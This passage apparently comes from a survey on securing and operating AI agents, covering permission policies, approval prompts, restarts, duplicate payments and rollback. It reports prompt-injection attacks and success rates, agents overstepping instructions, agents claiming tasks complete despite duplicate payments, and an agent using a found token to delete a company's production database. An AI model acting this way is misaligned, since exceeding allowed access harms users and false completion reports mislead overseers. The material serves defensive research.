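Luo and Leon-Garcia ran a prototype 150 times on three applications. In half the runs, they showed every agent the descriptions of all the tools. The agents in those runs attempted 187 actions outside their permissions, and the prototype blocked every attempt. Luo and Leon-Garcia do not present this as a security evaluation, and a script approved every request for human review. They also leave open how to enforce limits that need judgement, such as whether a message reveals confidential plans.

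### Policies that a model writes

Writing a separate policy by hand for every task would often take longer than the task. Progent has a language model do it.

1. Before the agent reads any outside text, the model turns the user's request into rules about tools and their arguments.
2. Progent compares each tool call with the rules and refuses any call that none of them allows.
3. When a tool returns new information, the model may propose a new set of rules.
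4. A solver, a program that settles questions of logic, determines whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones refused. If not, the new rules take effect at once. Otherwise they need approval.

In the Slack example, a change that limits messages to the user's own account takes effect automatically. Adding the email-sending tool requires approval, even if an injected instruction has fooled the model that writes the rules.

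On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent, Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. Shi and colleagues set it to approve every expansion of the agent's permissions automatically, so a careful reviewer might do better. The initial rules accounted for most of the reduction, since the rate was 2.5% without any updates. On ASB, another benchmark for prompt injection, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, and hand-written rules reduced it to zero.

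In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) got a weaker result when they ran Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks with a smaller open model. They compared Progent with their own system, NOMOS, which takes its rules from an organisation's written policy instead of each user's request.

| Defence on the banking tasks | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
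|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

With only 16 tasks, chance could explain the difference between the two systems in the last column. Twelve of the 16 attacks that got past Progent came from two requests to pay a bill, neither of which named the payee's account. The teller's request to pay an invoice also omits the account. Rules derived from such a request cannot restrict the payee, so they allow a payment to the attacker's account.

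NOMOS stopped these attacks by allowing payments only to accounts that the user had named or that appeared in the transaction history. In one of the two tasks, it also refused the genuine payment, because the correct account number appeared only in the bill. In eight of 288 attacked runs, the agent diverted money to someone already in the transaction history, which the rule permits.

Models also write rules that cannot work. Yu and colleagues had a model write a rule from an instruction that users must be authenticated before any action. The rule blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication. NOMOS checks for such defects by comparing the rules with the tools' descriptions. It repaired or rejected 37% of the proposed rules for an airline and 13% of those for a shop.

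Yu and colleagues then tested the surviving rules on τ²-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. Among calls that changed a booking, an order or other stored data, the share that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. The rules did not do significantly worse than 16 rules the researchers had written by hand, but the test was too small to show that the two sets were equally good.

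Hand-written rules are also prone to error, according to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), even though *Progent* offers tools for checking them. Good hand-written rules can be very effective. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), no attack succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 when it used Progent with such rules. While under attack, the agent completed about 60% of the banking tasks and 88% of the office tasks.

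### What stricter rules cost

The choice of policy can affect an agent's usefulness more than the software that enforces it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tests two policies on the same enforcement system, FORGE. Both kept the attack success rate on AgentDojo below 1%. The agent completed 62.5% of ordinary tasks under a policy that tracked where values came from, and 33.2% under one that labelled data by sensitivity and trustworthiness. It completed 83.7% with only AgentDojo's own filter, in which a model picks the tools for each task.

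Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, tested which kinds of rule stop enough attacks to justify their false alarms. For each task, a model wrote a plan listing the permitted tools, some of their arguments and the order of the steps. Shavit then checked recorded runs of a GPT-4o agent against these plans. The full plans reduced the attack success rate from 45.7% to 3.3% but flagged at least one call in 40% of ordinary tasks.

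The plain list of tools provided most of the protection, and the ordering rules caused the most trouble. Shavit then dropped the ordering rules and stopped checking calls that only read the user's own data. Attack success was 4.3%, and the share of ordinary tasks flagged fell to 27.6%. With AgentDojo's simple filter, attack success was 6.5%, with no reduction in the number of ordinary tasks completed. These figures assume that an agent gives up after a refusal, but a live agent might find another route.

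Newer models make the benefit harder to measure. In a small live trial with a current agent, Shavit saw no successful attacks even without the checks. *aiAuthZ* (2026) reports the same result for two 2026 models on the banking tasks. A strict list of allowed payees reduced the tasks they completed from 100% to 80%, because it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. The models still made seven calls that served the attacker, and the gateway blocked them all. With only 20 attacks in each condition, the test could easily have missed a rare success. But on this benchmark, a company that uses a current model may now notice that strict rules block legitimate work before it notices any protection from them.

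### How people respond to approval prompts

When the rules do not settle a question, most of these designs refer it to a person. Progent would refer only 6% of its rule updates to a person. Coding agents ask for permission much more often, and people nearly always agree.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

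The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than usual. Anthropic also used the study to support a product change. Its auto mode replaces most prompts with a model that reviews each action, and this model blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the model did less well on a small set of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, missing 17% of them.

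People seem to pay more attention when they are asked to approve something larger. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests.

The content of a prompt also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the agent was running with automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script may contain anything.

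Agent software may treat a user's repeated approvals as a considered preference. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, and advise developers to separate what an agent is technically allowed to do from what the user intended.

Asking people to write their own rules did not solve the problem in the one controlled comparison. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the user's requests. One group decided whether to allow each action. Another first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories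 of action, such as spending money.

The group that decided on every action blocked about 60% of the excessive ones, while the group with rules blocked about 40%. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still reached them as prompts, and they approved two thirds of the excessive actions in those prompts. The 16 "never" rules stopped 31 actions without a prompt. Yan added participants to the group with rules after the random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison somewhat.

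### Will blanket grants return?

Defenders of declared rules argue that even imperfect rules are useful. AWS argues that a checkpoint outside both the model and the application gives a company one place to audit, and that the model cannot bypass this checkpoint. Even a coarse rule limits the damage. If an invoice or a complaint misleads John's agent, the agent still cannot pay a $5,000 refund or open the payroll. Shavit's results support this view, since a plain list of tools provided most of the protection.

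Critics expect companies to repeat what happened with Java's Security Manager. Few applications enabled it, and most of those that did received every permission. There are already signs of this. Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let it run some shell commands without asking. It found that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off. Anthropic now suspends the broadest of these rules while auto mode is on.

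For coding agents, the critics have the better evidence. The person who writes the rules is also the one interrupted, and can end the interruptions with one broad rule. Narrow rules are also hard to write for a shell. By contrast, a refund tool takes only a few values, and the security team that sets its limit isn't waiting for refunds to go through. Anthropic and Yan studied people who supervised their own agents, so their results are weaker evidence about rules for tools like this. Such rules may be more likely to fail through a small exception than through a blanket grant. In Tran-Truong and colleagues' tests, allowing one extra destination let most attacks through.

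## Can a platform stop, move and restart an agent safely?

A permission rule determines whether the bank's agent may start a payment, but not what happens if the host stops the agent halfway through. Hosts routinely stop programs to install updates, free memory or move work to another machine. Application servers could do this safely because component authors supplied lifecycle callbacks and kept state in a storable form. This let the server passivate an idle component, meaning save its state and remove it from memory, and restore it later. If the component was in a transaction, the server had to wait for it to finish, but seldom for long, because a method such as a bank transfer finishes quickly.

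An agent's run can last for hours and include many model and tool calls that are not covered by a single transaction. It may also wait days for a supervisor to approve a payment. A host built for short requests may treat the waiting agent as idle and remove it, and the host cannot postpone every update until a long run ends. According to Cloudflare's *Durable execution with fibers*, its platform evicts an agent after roughly 70 to 140 seconds without requests or open connections, and restarts agents once or twice a day for code updates and similar reasons. A two-day run is therefore likely to be interrupted several times.

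### Fourteen contracts between framework and platform

Docker's documentation describes OS containers as disposable, while LangGraph's is written for agents whose conversations and paused runs will continue. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak, 2026) examines what happens when developers combine the two. It defines an operational contract as a guarantee a deployment must provide so that the agent still behaves as required when the platform stops, restarts or replaces it.

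The researchers derived the contracts from the official documentation of LangGraph, Docker, Docker Compose and Kubernetes. A language model extracted LangGraph's requirements and paired each one with a platform event that could violate it. A script confirmed that every quotation appeared in the documentation. Two of them then reviewed the 45 candidate contracts, rejected 11 and merged the other 34 into 14.

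To see whether real deployments met these contracts, the researchers examined 433 public agent systems. All were Python projects on GitHub with at least ten stars that used LangGraph and came with instructions for building an OS container. At least one contract applied to 327 of them. The table shows six of the 14 contracts.

| What the deployment must ensure | Systems it applies to | What the files showed |
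|---|---|---|
| Saved state survives a restart | 265 | 99 broke the contract (37.4%) |
| Saved state survives replacement of the OS container | 265 | 110 broke it (41.5%) |
| Running work has time to finish before a stop | 27 | all eight that the researchers could judge broke it |
| Interrupted runs resume | 61 | 54 had no way to resume them |
| Repeated actions do no harm | 87 | only a test run can show this |
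| Outside resources do not stay in use after a kill | 22 | 14 broke it |

Replacement does more damage than a restart because it also discards the files inside the OS container. Of the 99 systems that lost state on a restart, 77 had no persistent storage. The other 22 had a database or something similar but never saved the agent's state in it.

Developers were no more careful when a run had to wait for a person. Of the 56 systems that paused for human input and that the researchers could judge, 23 lost the paused run on a restart. At the bank, a supervisor could approve a payment and find that the paused run was gone.

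The researchers inferred from each system's code whether it needed durable state. Some of the 99 systems may be demonstrations whose owners don't mind losing a chat. But the researchers recorded a violation only when they found evidence of one, so the true rates in this sample could also be higher.

They then tested 12 of the systems, changing only the connection to the model and the credentials. To test whether a conversation survived, they replayed an old one, restarted or replaced the OS container, and asked a question about the conversation. A program between the agent and the model recorded whether the earlier messages still reached the model, so nobody had to judge the answer. Other tests interrupted a run while it was waiting for the model.

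Fourteen of the 16 predicted violations appeared when the systems ran. The researchers had also predicted that eight contracts would hold. Seven did, and the test of the eighth was inconclusive. Reading a project's files therefore seems a good way to find these faults before they do harm. The results do not measure how common the faults are, because the researchers chose the 12 systems to cover as many contracts as possible. The larger survey covers only public projects that use LangGraph, so its percentages may not apply to other frameworks or to companies' private systems.

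### Ten seconds for work that may take three minutes

One contract concerns draining, which means letting running work finish before a program exits. When Docker stops an OS container, it first sends the program SIGTERM, a request to shut down. If the program is still running after a set period, ten seconds by default, Docker sends SIGKILL, which ends it immediately. When LangGraph's production server receives SIGTERM, it gives running work up to 180 seconds to finish.

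Suppose the bank updates its agent while the agent is reading a long invoice and needs another 40 seconds.

1. At zero seconds, Docker sends SIGTERM and the server starts to drain.
2. At ten seconds, Docker sends SIGKILL. The agent needed 30 more seconds, and the server would have waited another 170.
3. The run ends wherever it happens to be, and everything since its last checkpoint is lost.

Docker and LangGraph both behave as documented here. An administrator can prevent the problem by giving Docker a longer grace period, but all eight production-server deployments that Mastouri and colleagues could judge kept the default. They tested two of the eight, and in both the server began to drain but ran out of time. In three systems with their own draining code, the agent never received SIGTERM because Docker sends the signal only to the first process in the OS container, and that process did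 not pass it on.

A longer period does not help every run. In July 2026, a user on LangChain's forum described production runs that outlasted the full 180 seconds (*Long-running run getting cancelled by aggressive workers scale down*). The server cancelled those runs and left another instance to retry them.

LangChain, the company that develops LangGraph, has since added a way to hand runs over. The server stops a run at the end of its current step, and another worker continues from the checkpoint. This requires a Postgres database and a recent version of LangGraph. LangChain turned it on by default in the first release candidate of server version 0.20, but operators have to turn it on themselves in 0.18.1, the latest stable version in LangChain's changelog. The server also does not cancel a step that has already begun, so a model call that lasts longer than Docker's ten-second limit would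 still end with the process.

### Payments that happen twice

Suppose an agent's next step is to pay an invoice. The runtime sends the payment and then saves a checkpoint recording that the step is complete. If the host kills the process between the two, the money has gone but the last saved checkpoint still shows the step as unfinished. When the run resumes, the runtime repeats the step and pays the supplier twice.

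If the host saved the checkpoint before making the payment and killed the process between the two steps, the resumed run would skip a payment that nobody had made. Saving more often shortens the gap between an action and its record but does not remove it. Saved state alone therefore cannot satisfy the contract on repeated actions, and a host that reliably resumes interrupted runs creates more chances to repeat a step.

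On both production servers tested, the interrupted runs resumed 10 to 221 seconds later and repeated the interrupted step, including its model call. A research agent had no way to resume, so after a kill someone had to submit the request again, and the agent repeated every model call it had made before the interruption.

Other frameworks have similar problems. *ACRFence* (2026) surveyed 12 frameworks and found that none guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once. It also describes a possible attack in which a payee who controls one of the agent's tools causes a crash just after a payment, so that the restored agent pays again.

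In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested five frameworks and found that no two behaved alike. LangGraph repeated completed work after a crash but not after a planned pause. CrewAI ran completed methods again, contrary to its documentation. A developer who moves an agent between frameworks may get different behaviour without warning.

Khan also found that when several processes resumed the same paused run at the same time, the approved action usually ran once for each process. If the bank's software sent a supervisor's approval to three machines because the first seemed slow, the supplier might receive three payments.

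### Why checking before a retry is not enough

An agent could ask the payment service whether the first payment went through before trying again. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live*, tested this in 25,930 trials with nine models and six simulated services. Li studied requests that failed or timed out, not restarts, but a restarted agent often also cannot tell whether its last request took effect.

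Checking worked well when the service had carried out the request and only its reply was missing. In that case, the six strongest models repeated the action in 0.5% of trials. When the request was still on its way, they repeated it in 56% of trials, because the agent checked, found no payment and sent another request, and then the first one arrived as well.

Li proves that checking cannot solve this unless the agent knows the longest possible delay. Until a late request arrives, every check gives the same result as it would if the request had been lost. An agent that eventually resends a lost request will therefore also resend a late one if the delay is long enough, and pay twice. Waiting helps if delays are short and predictable. When they varied from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour before checking still led to duplicates in 16% of trials.

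The usual remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that the caller attaches to a request. The service carries out each key's request at most once and returns the original result if the same key arrives again. When Li made every service accept keys, the share of trials with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. All the remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key when they retried. After a restart, the key helps only if the runtime saved it before sending the request or can regenerate it.

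The choice of agent runtime made almost no difference in Li's tests. Platforms also can't rely on agents to report a duplicate. In 90% of the trials that had one, the agent said it had completed the task.

### Whether the host should take over the duty

Mastouri and colleagues also searched 39,261 code changes and bug reports for developers' repairs of these failures. They identified 122, covering 12 of the 14 contracts. Of the repairs, 95 (78%) changed only application code, and 80 (66%) fully restored the guarantee.

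The incomplete repairs often needed support from the platform. Thirteen of them dealt with draining, and 11 of those added or improved the draining code but left Docker's ten-second limit in place. Of the 23 repairs for interrupted runs, 11 were partial, including eight that reported the interrupted run but did not resume it.

The researchers think their results support stronger defaults in frameworks and platforms, because many developers had solved the same problem separately. In 12 projects, for example, developers replaced an in-memory checkpointer with one that wrote to storage. A host could provide a storage-backed checkpointer by default, so that each project doesn't have to add its own.

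The 78% figure is weaker support than it looks, because developers repair what they control. An agent's author can edit its code in an afternoon but cannot change LangGraph or Docker. The two predicted failures that never happened are better evidence. Both concerned one system whose own files did not set it up to wait for its database or to store its conversations safely, but the ready-made server image it used did both.

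Restate, which sells software for running such programs, gives another reason in *Agent checkpointing is far from production-grade resiliency*. A checkpoint library runs inside the agent's process and stops with it, so something outside the process has to detect the failure and restart the run. Restate benefits from this argument, but the LangGraph study supports it. Of the 54 background systems with no way to resume a run, 28 kept their saved state through a restart but had nothing to continue the work.

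The host cannot make repeated actions safe on its own. It can attach an idempotency key, but the payment service has to honour it, and someone has to know which actions are safe to repeat. Only five of the 122 repairs added a key or similar guard to an outside action, all five in application code.

### Two designs that put more into the host

Temporal and Cloudflare both offer hosts that do more of this work, in different ways.

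Temporal provides durable execution, in which the host records a program's progress so that the program can continue after a crash. The developer defines the order of the steps in a workflow and puts operations such as model calls and payments into functions called Activities. Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Python SDK* explains how recovery works. For the invoice, recovery would go as follows.

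1. The workflow asks for an Activity that reads the invoice, and Temporal records the request and then the result.
2. The process crashes before the workflow asks for the payment.
3. When Temporal stops hearing from the process, by default after ten seconds, it gives the job to another worker.
4. The new worker runs the workflow code from the beginning with the original input. When it reaches the invoice Activity, it uses the recorded result instead of running the Activity again.
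5. Once the recorded events run out, the worker continues normally and requests the payment.

For recovery to work, the workflow must issue the same commands in the same order every time it runs. In Temporal's example, a program waits four hours if a random number is at least 50. It draws 84 the first time and 14 during recovery, so the commands no longer match the record and recovery stops. A language model can also give a different answer each time. If the developer calls it in an Activity, recovery reuses the recorded answer, so the agent's earlier decisions stay the same.

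Cloudflare's design is closer to an application server's component. According to Cloudflare's *Agent class internals*, a developer extends a class called Agent, and the host calls its methods when the agent starts or receives a message. The agent can save state to a database with `setState()`. This state survives eviction, but ordinary variables and open network requests are lost. For longer jobs, the developer calls `stash()` to save a snapshot, which the host writes before the next line of code runs. Each snapshot replaces the previous one.

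| | Temporal | Cloudflare |
|---|---|---|
| What the host saves | the input, the workflow's commands and the results of Activities | the state and snapshots that the developer chooses |
| When it saves | as each event occurs | when the agent's code calls `setState()` or `stash()` |
| What runs after a crash | the workflow from its beginning, with recorded results | a recovery method, which receives the last snapshot |
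| What the developer must do | keep the workflow predictable | save the right data and write the recovery method |

Cloudflare calls a recovery method instead of running the interrupted function again. The method can continue from the snapshot, start over, tell the user or do nothing. This suits an agent whose next action depends on how old the job is or what has changed since. But if the developer hasn't written a recovery method, the default for simple jobs logs a warning and deletes the record, so the job is lost.

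Temporal and Cloudflare can both repeat an action if the process dies after taking it but before recording it. If the process dies after a payment goes through but before Temporal records the result, a retry may pay again. The same can happen on Cloudflare if the agent dies between paying and calling `stash()`.

A host that keeps a durable record of an agent's state can also remove the need for a persistent checkpointer in the agent. Temporal's *LangGraph integration* tells developers who run LangGraph on Temporal to use the in-memory checkpointer if their code needs one, because Temporal keeps the durable record. In most of the deployments that Mastouri and colleagues studied, an in-memory checkpointer would lose the agent's state on a restart.

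### Resuming under new code

The bank may update an agent's program while the agent waits several days for approval. LangChain's *Managing State Schema Changes Across LangSmith Deployment Versions* warns that a saved conversation may then resume on the new version. If the developers have renamed a field in the agent's state, the new field is empty and the old data stays under a name that nothing uses. On Temporal, unless the developers have used its versioning tools, a changed workflow may issue commands that do not match its recorded history. Recovery then fails and retries until someone corrects the code.

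Restate avoids this by keeping each run on the version of the code it started with and sending only new requests to the latest version. Old versions therefore have to stay available. If a supervisor takes a week to approve a payment, the bank must keep the old program for that week, along with any bug the update was meant to fix.

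## Can an agent's actions be rolled back?

Resuming an interrupted run helps the bank's agent finish its work, but if the agent has done the wrong work, the bank needs to undo it. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li et al., 2026) cites a survey of companies in which 79% of respondents had reversed something an agent did. Researchers have studied rollback less than agents' memory. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep state between tasks and calls rollback the rarest capability.

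Managed containers have rolled back components' work for decades, but only in databases and other resources that take part in a transaction. An agent may also write files, run commands, send messages and call other companies' services.

### Transactions across several databases

If AccountTransfer debits an account in one database and credits an account in another, the first database might commit while the second fails. The container prevents this with two-phase commit.

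1. Work. The container's transaction manager starts a transaction and enlists both databases. The debit and the credit run, and each database locks the rows they change so that nobody else can alter them.
2. Prepare. When the method returns, the manager asks each database whether it can commit. Before a database answers yes, it writes enough to disk to complete or undo the change, even after a crash.
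3. Decision. If both answer yes, the manager records a decision to commit in its own log. If either answers no or fails to answer in time, the manager decides to roll back.
4. Completion. The manager sends its decision to both databases. They make the changes permanent or undo them, then release their locks. If one of them is down, it gets the decision when it restarts.

A database that has voted to commit cannot change its vote, because the other database may already have committed. If the transaction manager crashes before sending its decision, both databases have to keep the rows locked until it recovers. Bank transfers are short, so this seldom causes trouble. But if an agent kept a transaction open while a supervisor considered a payment, the accounts could stay locked for days.

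Every resource also has to support the protocol, and most web services offer only operations that take effect immediately. Card payments are a partial exception, since a shop can reserve an amount and collect it later.

Nobody can undo an email once the recipient has read it. An application server can enlist a message queue in a transaction, so that a request to send an email leaves the queue only if the transaction commits. This prevents emails about payments that failed. It does not help if the payment succeeds and the bank later discovers that it paid the wrong supplier.

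### Sagas and compensation

In *Sagas* (1987), Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed another method for long jobs. A saga divides a job into short transactions, each of which commits immediately and releases its locks. For each transaction, the developer also writes a compensation, which is a later action that offsets it. If the transactions are `T1` to `Tn` and their compensations are `C1` to `Cn`, the system is designed to produce one of two results.

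```
T1, T2, ..., Tn                      every step succeeds
T1, T2, ..., Tj, Cj, ..., C2, C1     step j+1 fails, so the system compensates in reverse
```

A shop's order might have three steps.

| Step | Action | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | reserve the goods | release them |
| 2 | charge the customer | refund the payment |
| 3 | ship the goods | ask the customer to return them |

If shipping fails, the system refunds the payment and then releases the goods. The order agent in the Jakarta draft has no such mechanism, because each of its transactions covers only one method.

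After a database rolls back a charge, the account looks as if the charge had never happened, whereas a refund leaves both payments on the customer's statement. Before the refund, the customer may have paid an overdraft fee, and another shopper may have found the goods out of stock and bought them elsewhere. The refund can also fail, so the system must be able to retry it without paying the customer twice.

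Sagas suit jobs whose steps the developer knows in advance. An agent chooses its steps as it runs, so someone would have to supply a compensating action for every tool it might use. That is feasible for a tool that charges a card, but a shell command can do almost anything, so no single action can offset every possible command.

### Holding back a whole task

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime that intercepts each of an agent's tool calls and delays actions it cannot undo. The runtime treats everything the agent does for one task as a single unit, called a semantic transaction.

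- Changes to files go into shadow state, a separate view of the agent's workspace. The agent can read its own changes, but nobody else sees them yet.
- Outward actions, such as messages and requests to other services, go into an outbox. Each entry records the destination, the contents and an idempotency key.

Cordon also records each result's lineage, meaning the earlier results it came from. When the agent finishes, a validator examines the files, the outbox and the lineage together. Cordon can commit the transaction `T` only if three conditions hold.

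```
commit(T)  requires  valid(T, C)  and  staged(E)  and  recoverable(W, D)
```

`C` stands for the current constraints, which are the user's intent, the agent's authority and the company's policy. The outward effects `E` must still be in the outbox, and Cordon must still be able to reverse the local writes `W` and deletions `D`.

Waiting until the last step is done lets the validator evaluate the steps together. A validator that has only a chat message to check cannot distinguish a summary of public information from one of a secret file.

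### A log, a summary and a chat message

The main example is an agent that investigates a service failure. The logs it needs to read contain an API key, which is a password for another program.

1. Reading. The agent reads the logs. Cordon gives the result an identifier and treats it as containing a secret.
2. Summarising. The agent runs commands that summarise the failures. Cordon runs them on a temporary copy of the workspace and records that the summary came from the logs.
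3. Writing. The agent writes a note on how to repair the service. The note goes into shadow state.
4. Sending. The agent asks to post the summary to a Slack channel. Cordon puts the message in the outbox.
5. Validation. The validator follows the lineage from the logs to the summary and from the summary to the message. This path leads from a secret to an outside destination, so the transaction is valid only if that channel may receive the information.
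6. Commit or abort. If the transaction is valid, Cordon copies the note into the real workspace and releases the message. If not, it discards the note and cancels the message. When policy calls for approval, a person can allow this particular message without giving the agent a general permission.

An ordinary filter would search the message for the key and might miss it if the agent had encoded or reworded it. Cordon instead relies on where the text came from.

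After Cordon itself crashes, it aborts any task that had not started running commands. If the commands had only partly run, it flags the task for human review because it cannot tell what they completed. It does not resend a message that may already have gone out unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed. Agent libOS is similarly cautious about repeating calls whose outcome is uncertain.

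### How Cordon performed

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows, which combined nine categories of existing defence with five kinds of risk, including leaking a secret, changing a sensitive file and deleting many files at once.

| Set-up | Stopped in time | Noticed only afterwards | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Adapted existing defences | 14 | 5 | 26 |
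| Cordon | 45 | 0 | 0 |

Chen and colleagues built the workflows themselves, around the kinds of risk that Cordon is meant to catch, and also wrote the adapted versions of the existing defences. The results show that checking the whole task can catch combinations that narrower checks miss, but a perfect score on such a test does not predict how Cordon would perform against attacks that someone else designed.

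A separate test of rollback ran 15 trials of five prepared failures. Cordon rolled back the changes in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, left no unwanted changes, and allowed the work to resume every time. Two standard Git commands left a median of 73 differences and never allowed the work to resume. A more thorough clean-up with Git succeeded in 12 trials but failed when the agent had changed a file's permissions.

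The 4.17 milliseconds cover only the rollback. With the failed step and the check afterwards included, Cordon took about 179 milliseconds and the Git methods took 100 to 111. Cordon's rollback is quick because Cordon does more of its work before a failure.

Chen and colleagues report that Cordon made tasks 24.6% to 27.9% shorter on average, but this excludes waits for approval. With the waits included, average task time rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds when a fixed policy approved every request, and fell to 23.6 seconds when the policy rejected risky ones. Much of the saving came from stopping risky work early, which would not happen in a harmless task.

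Cordon did not noticeably reduce agents' success at ordinary work. On a subset of τ-bench, which tests customer-service tasks, agents scored 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it. On a subset of Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a command line, they scored 100% both with and without it.

### Restoring files and running programs together

Cordon's prototype copies the workspace for each command, which takes longer as the workspace grows. It also mainly handles files, but an agent's work may depend on running programs, such as a test server. Restoring only the files would leave such a program with data in memory that no longer matches the restored files.

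*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox that restores files and program memory together. It is mainly for agents that try several solutions to a problem and go back when one fails. In the paper's tests, each step changed on average about 12% of a program's memory and 0.005% of the files, so DeltaBox saves only the changes.

DeltaBox stores files in layers. At a checkpoint, it freezes the current layer and puts an empty one on top for later changes. To roll back, it switches to the layers that were in place at the checkpoint. It also keeps a frozen copy of the agent's process and restores memory by starting a new process from that copy. It makes checkpoints while the agent is waiting for the model's reply and has no action in progress.

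On recorded attempts to repair real software, DeltaBox took 1.86 milliseconds on average to roll back. Two other sandboxes that Dong and colleagues tested took 425 and 644 milliseconds because they restored a whole virtual machine. DeltaBox takes about nine milliseconds when it has discarded the frozen process and must read a saved copy. The only files it restores are those in the task's repository, so changes elsewhere in the virtual machine remain.

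*Crab* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) addresses crashes more than experiments. It argues that runtimes save either too little or too much. Saving only the conversation leaves out the programs an agent has installed, while saving everything after every turn is wasteful because most turns change nothing worth saving. Crab watches file and process changes from outside the sandbox and saves only what a turn has changed. If the model replies before the save is complete, Crab holds the reply until it is.

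To test recovery, Wu, Chang and colleagues replayed successful runs and crashed each one once at a random point. For one agent on Terminal-Bench, restoring only the conversation gave a correct result in 8% of runs, compared with 100% for Crab.

That comparison uses the weakest method. Restarting the task from scratch and saving everything after every turn also reached 100%, but Crab was faster. It stayed within 1.9% of the time of a crash-free run, while restarting took up to 1.67 times as long. Saving everything took up to 3.78 times as long when 96 sandboxes shared a machine.

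The 8% figure also depends on replaying fixed actions, because a live model can repair some of the damage. In a smaller test on 50 tasks, restoring only the conversation succeeded in 6% of replays but in 28% of runs with a live model.

Neither system undoes anything outside its sandbox. Dong and colleagues say that a remote database write needs a transaction at the service, a delayed output or a compensating action. *Planarian* (2026), a newer rollback runtime, also treats only state inside the OS container as local. If a sandbox crashes while running a command from an agent outside it, Crab restores the sandbox and issues the command again, which can repeat the command's effects outside the sandbox.

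### The deletion at PocketOS

AI Incident Database's *Railway API* records that on 24 April 2026 a coding agent in the Cursor editor, reportedly running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which sells software to car rental businesses. The agent had found an access token on disk and used it to call the API of Railway, which hosted the database. According to Particle News' *AI agent wipes PocketOS database and backups in 9 seconds*, the agent later wrote that it had guessed instead of checking what the call would affect, though a model's account of its own mistake is weak evidence of the cause.

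Railway kept the backups in the same volume, or storage unit, as the database, so they did not help. gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026) reports that the newest backup PocketOS could recover without help was three months old. Rental businesses rebuilt their reservations from payment records, calendars and emails during an outage that lasted more than 30 hours.

Railway then recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. Railway still had a disaster-recovery snapshot, which could restore what the database held before the deletion. It could not undo the hours of lost service or recover any bookings the businesses had since taken by other means.

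Restoring the agent's sandbox would not have recovered the deleted volume, because the volume belonged to an outside service. That service had a way to undo deletions, but the agent's call bypassed it. In *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about another customer's loss that month, a Railway employee explained that customers had 48 hours to reverse a deletion made through the website. Deletions through the programming interface, which agents use, were immediate and permanent.

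Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both, as daily.dev's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* summarises. The delay works like Cordon's outbox, except that the service holds the action, so the delay protects customers whichever agent or runtime sends the request.

A service can delay only the operations it recognises as deletions, and Railway's delay covers only the deletion of whole volumes and similar resources. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted data with a command inside the database asked for the same kind of recovery. Railway's staff called this a very different scenario because their safeguards concerned deletions made through Railway itself.

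Recovery can also be incomplete. A Russian news report, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), describes an agent running Claude Opus 5 that destroyed a production database it had mistaken for a test one. Backups saved only part of the data.

### Returning to a changed world

While the bank rolls back its agent, other people continue to work. Wu, Li and colleagues describe the result as a mixture of states from different times.

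```
state after rollback = what the checkpoint saved, as it was then
                     + what the checkpoint left out, in whatever state it is
                     + the outside world, as it is now
```

Each part may be correct even though the combination could never have occurred in an uninterrupted run. The paper identifies five causes of such combinations, which the table applies to the bank's agent.

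| Cause | What could happen at the bank |
|---|---|
| The checkpoint omits some of the agent's state | the conversation returns but the payment file it mentions does not |
| Saved parts come from different moments | a note that the payee's account passed a check remains, but the file returns to an unchecked version |
| The outside world has changed | the supplier has closed the account that the agent checked |
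| The model chooses differently the second time | a supervisor approved one payment and the agent now proposes another |
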